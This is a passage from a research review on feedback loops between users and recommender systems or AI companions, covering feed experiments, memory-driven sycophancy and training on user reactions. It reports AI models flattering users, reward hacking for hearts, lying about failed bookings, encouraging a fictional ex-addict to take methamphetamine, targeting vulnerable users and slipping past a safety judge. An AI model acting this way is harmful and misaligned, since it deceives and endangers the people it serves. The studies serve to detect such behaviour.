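They also describe how a recommender can keep a preference near its starting point by showing a random mix of items whose pulls on the preference balance. For example, a listener whose taste lies midway between two related styles could hear both equally often. Repeating only the closest item fails, because even a close match pulls the preference towards itself. The mix is guaranteed to work only if the catalogue is varied enough, the original preference is known, and the user's sensitivity declines over time. If her sensitivity stays constant, her preference keeps moving around the starting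 point.

Preferences can narrow without self-reinforcement. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, modelled a user whose preferences shift slightly towards every recommendation, whether or not she likes it, in steps that shrink over time. They found that algorithms that rely heavily on their current best guess can polarise preferences.

### A recommender that destabilises stable users

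A recommender can also cause runaway among users whose opinions would settle without it. Mariano and Frasca (July 2026) showed this in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, using a model of people who influence one another and also hold on to their inner beliefs. The recommender chooses which stance to show each person on each topic. Its objective rewards agreement between recommendations and opinions, as a stand-in for engagement, and penalises polarisation, forceful recommendations and shifts away from the opinions people would otherwise have held, among other things.

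Whether the best policy under this objective is safe depends on the weights. For one person and one topic, with a negligible penalty on mismatched recommendations, their condition for safety reduces to:

polarisation weight + shift weight > (engagement weight)² / (4 × force weight)

Doubling the weight on engagement thus requires four times as much weight on polarisation and shift. If the condition holds, standard control theory applies and the best policy keeps opinions stable. If it fails, the best policy may let opinions grow without limit.

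In one of their examples, a single user has opinions on two linked topics, and the recommender scores best by always showing her a stance that is a fixed multiple of her current opinion. If the link is weak, a lasting one-unit change in the recommended stance moves her opinion by about half a unit, so the loop gain is about half the multiple. If the recommender matches her opinion, the gain is about 0.5 and her opinion settles. If it shows her a stance three times as strong as her own, the gain is about 1.5 and her opinion keeps getting more extreme.

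Mariano and Frasca assume that the platform knows every opinion exactly and can recommend a stance of any strength. They note that a realistic model would have to restrict the available recommendations. A catalogue of existing videos has a most extreme item. Once the recommender reached it, the opinion in this example would level off at about half that item's strength.

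## Did recommender systems escalate real users, and what carries over to conversation?

The best-known claim that a recommender system drives real people to extremes is about YouTube. In 2018 Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that the site kept recommending more extreme videos, leading from jogging to ultramarathons and from Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that this claim implies both that the recommendations grow more extreme and that watching them changes what people think.

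### Bots that copied real viewers

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested YouTube's recommendations in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these histories, 93 came from people who watched a lot of far-right news. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One account then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One played the top suggestion in the sidebar, one played a random sidebar suggestion, and one played a random suggestion from the homepage.

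The accounts that followed the recommender watched videos that were less partisan, on average, than those the real people watched. If the recommender had been pushing people towards extremes, the accounts' videos would have been more partisan. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content, and it did not change over the 60 videos, so there was no sign of gradual escalation either. People who had just watched several far-right videos in a row went on to watch more partisan content than the accounts that had copied them up to that point. Those bursts of far-right viewing therefore seem to have reflected a change in people's interests, not an overreaction by YouTube.

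A second experiment measured something close to d, the persistence on Wren's side of the loop. Accounts with a far-right history switched to a centrist person's videos. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, and a history four times as long didn't change that. A few remained on the homepage even after 90 videos, and a longer history slowed their decline there.

These results apply to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce what it called borderline content. The accounts also replayed months of viewing in two or three days. More fundamentally, an account replaying somebody's history has no preferences for the videos to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference between what the person watched and what the accounts following recommendations watched to the person's own preference, but YouTube's earlier suggestions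 may have helped form that preference.

### The amplification paradox

Other audits were more worrying. Haroon and colleagues, for example, used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos. Yet studies of real browsing found that people mostly reached these videos in other ways, such as subscriptions and links from other websites. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) asked why an algorithm that favours extreme content would not drive people to consume it.

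The simulation had 600 users, ranging from left to right, and 600 items in five topics from far left to far right. Each user valued some topics more than others, and only a few users valued the extreme ones highly. The recommender used collaborative filtering, which suggests what similar users have consumed, and offered 20 items at a time. After it had recorded everyone's choices, a new user with one item in her history began to choose.

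When the new user chose at random, the recommender offered her more and more extreme items wherever she started. If her first item was on the far right, the far-right share of her recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. When she used the same recommender but chose according to her tastes, she consumed extreme items no more often than if she had picked freely from the whole catalogue. The extreme topics produced these results because few people wanted them, not because they were political, so videos on Japanese carpentry could do the same.

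Horta Ribeiro and colleagues offer this simple model as an existence proof that the two sets of findings can be reconciled, and they tried only one set of parameters. It is still a useful warning for researchers who simulate users, including those who study dialogue. A simulated user with no tastes accepts whatever the system recommends, so simulations with such users overstate runaway escalation. But the users with tastes in this model could never change them, which rules out runaway escalation from the start. A fair test needs simulated users whose tastes resist the system but can also be changed by it.

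### What slanted recommendations did to opinions

Liu and colleagues tested the other half of Tufekci's claim on people. They built an imitation of YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants were shown one video and then chose each later one from four suggestions, watching up to five in total. Three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video just watched for some participants, and two did for the others. The three-to-one mix was more one-sided than YouTube's own. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. The team recruited 8,883 people for four experiments, but removing repeat and inactive participants reduced the total for the first three experiments from 7,851 to 6,044.

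Slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Conservatives who got them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than those who got balanced suggestions, about the difference that random clicking would produce. Liberals shifted only half as much, toward liberal videos. Opinions, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), hardly changed in either group. The only two detectable effects on opinion came from the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had begun with a conservative video moved 0.05.

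A weak measure does not explain these results. The three experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, and they did detect that starting with a liberal rather than a conservative video affected moderates who got slanted suggestions. In the fourth experiment, participants were assigned a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that grew steadily more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed at the same level.

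### Experiments on live feeds

Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election found no effect on polarisation when researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one or reduced posts from like-minded sources. More recent experiments on other platforms have found effects, most of them small.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people on X. For a week, one group saw 91% fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes than its control group, and another saw 23% more. On a 100-degree scale of warmth towards the opposing party, people who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The hostile posts also made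 people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but this effect did not appear in surveys after the experiment. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can change feelings within a week, but not evidence of a feedback loop between feed and user, because the extension applied the same rule to hostile posts whatever the participants did.

A much longer test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), covered Facebook, Reddit and X. It gave 9,386 people either their ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, posts that appealed across party lines, or reliable news. Over six months, the alternatives taken together narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees.

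The six-month intervention did not have a much larger effect than the one-week intervention. The difference should have been much larger if hostility and the feed had been reinforcing each other with a gain above one. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect had already levelled off, because users generally adjust to a new ranking within about three months. The comparison is rough because the two experiments changed different posts and measured warmth differently, and the longer one could not alter the feeds on participants' phones.

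Some effects of a feed do persist after people stop using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for people already using it had no comparable effect. Neither switch affected hostility between parties.

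This looks like hysteresis, and the researchers found a plausible mechanism. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed keeps showing the accounts a person follows. After seven weeks with the algorithm, newly exposed users had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than the comparison group did. This is part of a feedback loop, since the feed changed whom users followed and those choices changed the feed.

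However, much of the influence was one-way. The algorithm gave more prominence to conservative posts for both Democrats and Republicans, and the shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents. No participant went through both switches, so the two groups may have been different kinds of people. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) adds that a chronological feed can make a debate less segregated overall by spreading attention more evenly across the accounts people already follow, even if no individual becomes less hostile.

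The clearest feedback loop in real users comes from YouTube. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) followed 2,142 frequent viewers for a month. For some of them, a browser extension played news videos in a hidden tab for two weeks. YouTube then recommended more news and they watched more of it, which led to further news recommendations. The effect of recommendations on viewing was stronger than the reverse. But the extra news had no effect on the accuracy of people's beliefs, their political participation or their hostility towards the other party.

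A feedback loop can also favour extreme content. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rankings changed as participants made choices. Compared with a neutral ranking, a ranking that combined personalization with a reward for engagement made the audience more polarised and increased the consumption of ideologically extreme items. The experiment tested the two features together, so it cannot show how much personalization contributed.

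### What these experiments could have missed

In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) divide the loop into three links: what a user engages with affects what the system shows her, what it shows her affects what she thinks, and what she thinks affects what she engages with. They found some evidence for each link, but the studies measured these things so differently that nobody could combine the results into a complete loop. Yu and colleagues have since measured engagement and recommendations in the same people and surveyed their opinions. Those opinions did not change, so the study could not show how a change in opinion would affect viewing.

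The gain is the product of the strengths of the links, so one weak link is enough to keep it low. Suppose 80% of a lasting change in a user's engagement reaches her recommendations, 20% of that reaches her opinions, and 30% of that returns to her engagement. The gain is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3, or just under 0.05. These numbers are invented, but they fit the general pattern of the field results, in which recommenders respond readily to users but have little effect on their opinions.

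Slow loops are harder to rule out. After ten sessions, Ruth's suspicion was almost the same with a gain of 0.5 as with a gain of 2, and participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments had only one session. The six-month experiment partly answers this objection, but it tested whether better feeds reduce hostility, and people who have spent years with ordinary feeds may already be close to saturation.

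Averages can also hide large effects on a vulnerable minority. If one in 20 of Liu's participants had moved by 0.2 on the opinion scale, a large change for half an hour of video, the average would have moved by only 0.01, half the smallest shift the experiments could reliably detect. Liu's team looked for stronger effects by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but acknowledges that it could have missed a small, highly susceptible group. Hosseinmardi and colleagues oversampled extreme viewers, which answers this objection for YouTube's behaviour but not for how those viewers' opinions responded.

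### From a feed to a companion

The loop gain of a recommender is therefore probably well below one for the average user's political opinions. None of these experiments involved a companion, so the claims about companions below are inferences from how the two kinds of system work.

A recommender can only choose from existing content, and content that few people want is hard to come across on a feed. When Liu and colleagues analysed video transcripts, they found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations. A companion writes its replies for one user, so it can always go one step further than that user. ChatGPT could describe Micky Small's 87 earlier lives to her, even though nobody had made a video about them. Generation should therefore raise e, the user's influence on the companion, and it also removes the limit set by a catalogue's most extreme item. A companion can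 also use generation to counter escalation, for example by writing an objection to Ruth's exact theory about her sister, which no catalogue contains.

Companion users also have less choice than recommender users. In the amplification paradox, people's tastes protect them because they can skip most of what the recommender offers. A companion usually gives one reply at a time, and the user can ignore it or argue with it but can't pick a calmer one from a list of 20. This should raise the gain. The nearest evidence is the fourth experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which people couldn't choose their videos and increasingly extreme ones still had no detectable effect. That counts against lack of choice making a large difference, at least in a single sitting and on a subject as impersonal as the minimum wage.

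Disclosures probably raise the gain more than anything else on this list. A click is an ambiguous signal. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani cite evidence that people with strong partisan views often read the other side, perhaps to monitor what they hate. If Ruth tells Wren that her sister despises her, Wren receives the belief itself. The link between what people think and what they engage with seems weak on feeds but becomes almost direct here. A companion can then match her more closely, and in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, exact knowledge of a user's interests made those interests degenerate faster. But her disclosures would also give a companion much more information than clicks give a recommender for noticing that she was getting worse. The companion could then calm her, which would lower the gain.

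A feed carries many voices and a companion is only one, which could make the companion's influence either stronger or weaker. Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues saw an average of 158 posts a day, and even a slanted feed usually includes some disagreement. A conversation with a companion includes no one else who might disagree. The gain should rise if Wren replaces the other voices in Ruth's life, as it did when Wren replaced her friends, but it may hardly change if Wren is added to them. However, agreement from many apparently independent people could be more convincing than agreement from one chatbot, which would make a feed the stronger influence. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that it also matters whose voices people choose to hear, since the lasting changes involved accounts that people had decided to follow.

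Lastly, a companion can appear to care. This should raise b, its influence on the user, if people give more weight to a friend's opinion than to a stranger's post. It may also bring them back more often, which raises the gain too. And it allows a loop in which an attached user discloses more, the companion replies more warmly, and the user grows more attached. The feed experiments never measured this loop, so null results about political opinions are no evidence against it. Apparent care could instead lower the gain if the companion used it to disagree, since Ruth might accept a doubt from Wren that she would scroll past in a feed.

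Modest differences between a feed and a companion could produce a large difference in gain, because they multiply. Suppose a feed has a gain of 0.15. If a companion influenced the user twice as strongly, responded to her twice as strongly, and lost half as much of its state between sessions, its gain would be eight times as high, or 1.2, and the pair would keep escalating. If the feed's gain were 0.05, the same three changes would give 0.4, and the pair would settle. None of the feed experiments was designed to distinguish a gain of 0.05 from one of 0.15.

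## How do memory and conversation history change a companion's behaviour?

A companion can adapt to Ruth without any change to the language model behind it. The model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training, are the same for every user, and only the input differs. Each time Ruth sends a message, the software passes it to the model with the earlier messages in the conversation and any notes about her from previous conversations. The model writes a reply that fits all of this text and then retains nothing. Since everything that carries over is text, researchers can add, remove or replace it and compare the replies.

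### How a memory reaches the model

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe a typical memory system in three steps. One process extracts a bank of memories M from past conversations D. When the user sends a new request q, another process retrieves the memories R that seem related to it. The model G then generates the reply from both:

M = Extract(D), R = Retrieve(q, M), reply = G(q, R)

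When a memory system extracts memories from a conversation, it can leave out a date or an expression of doubt. It then retrieves memories that are similar to the request, whether or not they are true. Many errors occur in the last step, when the companion uses those memories to reply. In three of the memory systems that Xiang and colleagues tested, over 60% of errors occurred after the system had found the relevant memory.

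*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many chatbots usually place the same set of stored memories at the start of every conversation, instead of selecting from them. Users choose few of these memories themselves. ChatGPT used to rely on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip, to save a memory, but OpenAI's background process needs no such request. Columbia Journalism Review cites a study in which only 4% of memories came from a user's explicit instruction.

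### From a passing remark to a stored fact

Suppose Ruth writes, "My sister hasn't texted back. She can be a bit dismissive, or maybe I'm just tired." The extraction process stores "Ruth's sister is dismissive of her." This leaves out her uncertainty and the possibility that she was just tired. Three weeks later, Ruth asks whether to invite her sister to her birthday dinner. Wren replies that, given how dismissive her sister tends to be, she might enjoy the evening more without her. Ruth has forgotten the earlier conversation, so the reply seems to her like a second opinion. If she answers that even Wren has noticed, the process may then store an even firmer claim about her sister.

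Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested how often something like this happens in personal agents, which are assistants that keep their own notes on a user. They ran 1,600 tasks on 16 models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a scripted user made a doubtful claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then erased the conversation but kept the agent's notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat. One scripted user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and that people should catalogue everything under a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent noted this as a preference. The user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent wrote one with instructions to catalogue every item.

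In 38.8% of runs, the agent saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example as a background fact. In 25%, it didn't record that the claim came from the user. But a truly passing remark is more likely to be forgotten than Ruth's was. When the script worded the claim as a personal opinion, agents saved it in 23% of runs under Hermes-Agent and 7% under OpenClaw.

Mao and colleagues counted a later answer as a failure if it sided with the claim, reasoned from it, treated it as fact or stretched it further, and they averaged the rates of these four failures. The average was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. The agents chose what to save, so they might have endorsed the saved claims anyway. But a gap of 28.4 points remained between runs of the same task, so differences between the claims cannot explain most of the original gap.

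Newer models failed much less often. Under Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. Across the latest models from four families, the rate was 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without, compared with 75.9% and 47.3% for their predecessors. Mao and colleagues emphasise that saving a claim now multiplies the failure rate by 2.4, up from 1.6. The gap in percentage points, however, shrank slightly, from 28.6 to 24.

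### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used conversation histories from real people. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked the researchers' chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, whatever they would normally ask one. They averaged 90 queries each, all in one continuous conversation. The researchers then used these histories to test five models for agreement sycophancy and two of them for perspective sycophancy.

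Agreement sycophancy is excessive affirmation or flattery that protects the user's good opinion of themselves. The test used ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human raters in 81.5% of the cases they checked. The table shows how often each model was sycophantic without any history, and the estimated change in percentage points when it received a student's raw conversation or a memory profile distilled from it.

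| Model | No history | Raw conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a far larger effect than the conversation it summarised. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information a model has about the user. Agreement did not detectably vary with how well Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini understood a student's personality. Unrelated synthetic conversations containing no information about any student also raised agreement, by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. That part of the rise is not part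 of a feedback loop, because it would be the same whatever the user had written.

Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, and a model can do it without praising or agreeing with anyone. Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained possible government policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely the explanations reflected their own politics on a four-point scale. Access to the student's conversation history made no significant difference by itself, but ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when a model had inferred the student's politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing. Ruth tells Wren far more about herself than most students reveal while asking for help with coursework, so a companion should be able to mirror its user's outlook more often than these models could.

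In a larger test, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*) gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited agreement and measured how often the models agreed when the situation did not warrant it. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the message's fictional author directly before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 points on average, while a profile of somebody else hardly changed it. The effect of the matching profile ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The average is well below the largest figures from Jain and colleagues, but the two teams used different messages, models and definitions, so the difference doesn't show that the problem has shrunk.

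A companion's notes would probably also cover the user's moods. According to *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), information about the user's recent emotional state made Gemini 17 to 25 points more sycophantic on posts from the same Reddit forum. Models often did this by avoiding any judgement rather than openly taking the user's side. If Wren knows that Ruth has been low, it may stop suggesting that she could be wrong about her sister, even when she needs to hear it.

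### What changes when the memory is removed

PersistBench pairs stored beliefs with neutral questions that a model should answer without regard to them. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 200 such pairs on 18 models, three times each, and counted a failure if any of the three answers deferred to the stored belief. The median failure rate was about 98%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%, or 36% when only one answer per pair was counted. When the researchers disabled memory in five of the models, the average failure rate fell to about 30%. In a separate test on 50 pairs, they replaced the memories with ones from other pairs, and failure rates dropped to between 6% and 42%. The content of the memories therefore caused most of the failures. But the high rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built the benchmark with a search that favoured pairs on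 which models failed.

Sycophancy is only one way of making too much of a memory. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, also scored models for dragging personal details into unrelated answers and for returning to the same details again and again. On 1,700 questions, adding any of four memory systems to any of six models lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%. The systems retrieved memories even for questions that had nothing to do with the user. The models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. (Attention here is the weight a model gives to each part of its input.)

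One of the four systems, MemU, is a memory framework that its developers say is made for AI companions. With it, GPT-4o-mini's score for not automatically taking the user's side in moral and social dilemmas fell from 83 out of 100 to 48. Hu and colleagues also asked about plausible events that were missing from the stored history. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 for rejecting these false memories without a memory system, and between 22 and 27 with one. Part of that drop may occur only because a model with no records can reply that it has none. Still, a companion that confirms things that never happened could make a user's mistaken recollection much harder to correct.

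### How long the influence lasts

A stored note does not fade by itself, so the companion's persistence, d, should stay high. Removing a note can be hard. Mao and colleagues had the scripted user spend two turns asking an agent built on the model MiniMax-M3 to correct or delete what it had saved. About three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards, although the agent relied on them less. According to OpenAI's help pages, deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a separate memory made from it.

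A companion's notes can also go out of date. Xiang and colleagues found that after a user's preference had changed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still followed the old one in 16% of cases when it could read the whole dialogue, and in 22% to 49% when it used a memory system. If Ruth makes up with her sister, Wren may go on treating them as estranged.

The effect of a profile weakens over the course of a conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that its contribution fell from 7 points to about 4 after a long stretch of unrelated questions on maths, science and coding. But chatbots that put memories at the start of each conversation renew the effect every time, so someone who opens a new chat each evening should get the full effect again.

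Companies are working to make memory last longer. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI figures in which ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. Kim (2026), in *Character.AI Expands Memory Tools Amid Legal Scrutiny*, reports that Character.AI now lets users lock in key details about their characters' world. A locked detail has a d of one by design. Better memory could also lower d for false beliefs if it replaced outdated notes more reliably. None of these experiments followed a memory over weeks of use, so they can't show whether d is closer to 0.8 or 0.95, the difference that decided whether Ruth and Wren settled or kept escalating.

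### From sycophancy scores to the feedback loop

The user's influence on the companion, e, is the amount Wren's support rises for each further unit of Ruth's suspicion. Most of these experiments don't measure e, because they compare a stored belief with no belief. Two results come closer. Mao and colleagues kept the claim fixed and changed how settled it sounded. Under Hermes-Agent, later answers sided with the claim in 43% of runs when the user had voiced it as an opinion, and in 68% when the user had presented it as a signed note. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found unwarranted agreement in 14% of replies to users who sounded open to disagreement and 34% of replies to users who did not. So if Ruth sounds more settled and less open to disagreement as she grows more certain, Wren is likely to support her more, which would make e positive.

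None of these studies measured b, the companion's influence on the user. The scripted users could not change their minds, and Jain's students rated the political explanations without reporting whether their own views had changed. The results therefore can't be used to calculate a loop gain, but they do show that a companion can escalate without the user's involvement. Mao and colleagues tested whether a claim's influence on the agent's answers grew over three follow-up questions, which were the same whatever the agent replied. It grew in 50% of GPT-5.5's runs under Hermes-Agent and 9% of GPT-6-Sol's. In a real chat log, the same pattern could easily be mistaken for mutual escalation.

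The experiments also provide more evidence about beliefs than about attachment. In the evaluation of *ZifaMem*, a memory system for companions, every model tested tended to give more emotionally intelligent replies with organised memories than with the full raw history. Such replies might deepen a user's attachment, but the evaluation did not measure this. Memory can also put people off. Participants in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) described both unwelcome reminders of their past and a continuity they valued.

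Companions can personalize without mirroring. The profile made almost no difference to Claude 4.6 Opus, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of history. In PersistBench, how well a model used helpful memories was only weakly related to how often it deferred to stored beliefs, so good recall does not seem to require deference. Wren could store both that Ruth felt dismissed one evening when she was tired and that her sister had spent a weekend helping her move. If it mentioned both when Ruth asked about the birthday dinner, the reminder would tend to reduce her suspicion, and e would be negative.

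## What happens when companions are trained on their users' reactions?

A companion with fixed weights can already adapt to Ruth through its memory. Companies also change the weights, and some base those changes on users' reactions. This creates a slower feedback loop. Users upvote a reply, keep chatting or return the next day. The company turns those reactions into a score, trains the model to write replies that score higher, and releases the new version. Users then react to that version. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight versions of the underlying model between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month.

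### How a heart becomes a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by another Meta team, used the hearts that people can attach to replies from Meta AI, the company's general-purpose chatbot. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a reward model to read a conversation and estimate the chance that the latest reply will get one. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot wrote four replies to a message, the reward model scored them, and training made replies like the highest-scoring one more likely. Other reward models scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of messages.

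In a live test with at least a million messages per version, the version that put the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version that ignored them, or about 13 per 10,000 replies instead of 10. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it began to say goodbye when there was no reason to. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without providing what its designers wanted the score to measure.

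Training on hearts also halved the number of follow-up questions, so it tended to end conversations sooner. Rewarding long conversations should have the opposite effect. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, reports that in 2023 it trained its model to make a chat session less likely to end. In November 2025 it began training research on larger models to raise revenue and screen time. Both rose by 25% when it released larger models the next month, though the models' size may explain some or all of the increase. Under this kind of reward, any rise in time spent counts as a success.

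### Shared models and personal ones

Meta and Chai describe pooled training, in which a company trains shared models on many users' combined reactions. If a million people share a model, Ruth's upvotes make up about a millionth of the training signal. Wren would hardly change if Ruth stopped voting, so her own loop gain through pooled training is close to zero.

The gain for all users together could still be high. Suppose a flattering version makes people like flattery slightly more, so they reward it more, and the next version flatters them more. Wren would then grow more flattering even if Ruth had never voted, and in her chat log this would look like one-way influence.

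Pooled training can also raise Ruth's own gain indirectly, because the shared weights determine how the model uses a memory profile. If training rewards agreement with people whose profiles suggest they are lonely, the model will learn to respond to signs of loneliness. Ruth's influence on Wren, e, then rises even though nobody has trained a model on her specifically.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested a method between pooled and individual training. They summarised each user's past conversations as a persona and gave it to the reward model, which scored replies for that user, but all users still shared one set of weights. The team used logs of ChatGPT conversations, not a companion product. In a sample of 5,000 users from those logs, 85% seemed to prefer a serious tone and 5% a casual one, so a single pooled reward would tend to train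 the casual tone away. *Echo-N1* (2025) argues that companions need personalised rewards because no average over a population can define a good companion.

Individual training would go further and fit weights to one person, so Ruth's reactions would be the only training signal. She would get more honest disagreement if she upvoted it, but if she upvoted only agreement, other people's tastes would no longer limit how agreeable Wren became. Meta, Chai and OpenAI don't describe this kind of training in their accounts. Replika comes closest, since it tells customers that their votes teach their own companion, but it doesn't specify whether the votes change any weights or only what the app stores about the customer.

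Meta has also announced what its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls a "personalization loop". In April 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, that the company was just starting to build it. The loop would draw on a person's feed, profile, social connections and conversations with the AI, and Zuckerberg expected it to become "really compelling" as the AI got to know people better. He described giving the model more information to read, which resembles a very large memory profile, and did not mention training it on one person's reactions. But a detailed profile and training for engagement could reinforce each other, because a model trained for engagement can make more use of a detailed profile. When Patel worried about people "getting totally reward-hacked by our technology", Zuckerberg answered that people have a good sense of what they want.

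### Learning to mislead a few users

An early experiment showed how pooled training can produce harm aimed at particular people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had trained to be safe, and trained it further in four settings. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and other language models rated its replies on the users' behalf. The researchers then trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst.

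| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs again | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | Enjoying the action after taking it | To leave out the risks, so that more users took it |
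| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the first experiments every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic, particularly for people seeking therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population in which only 2% of users were exploitable. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes and gave the other 98% ordinary advice. It told the two groups apart by their background notes, which contained hints that the exploitable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held without those hints, as long as the notes differed in some other way.

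In one example, the chatbot told Pedro, a fictional former addict, to take methamphetamine to get through the week. Carroll told The Washington Post (*Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind*, 2025) that most users of such a chatbot would see only reasonable answers. A tester who read 100 random conversations would expect about two to involve exploitable users.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which helped in some settings and backfired in others. One was to mix standard safety data into the training material. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the material, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a harmful model looked safer. The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but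 in the booking setting it stopped the lies and taught the model to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the judge to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones.

The experiment covers only how the companion adapts to its users. The simulated users followed fixed instructions about what to reward, so their tastes could not change, and no conversation lasted more than two exchanges. The experiment shows that training can create a very high e for a few people, but not what would happen to them.

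### What training with real users adds

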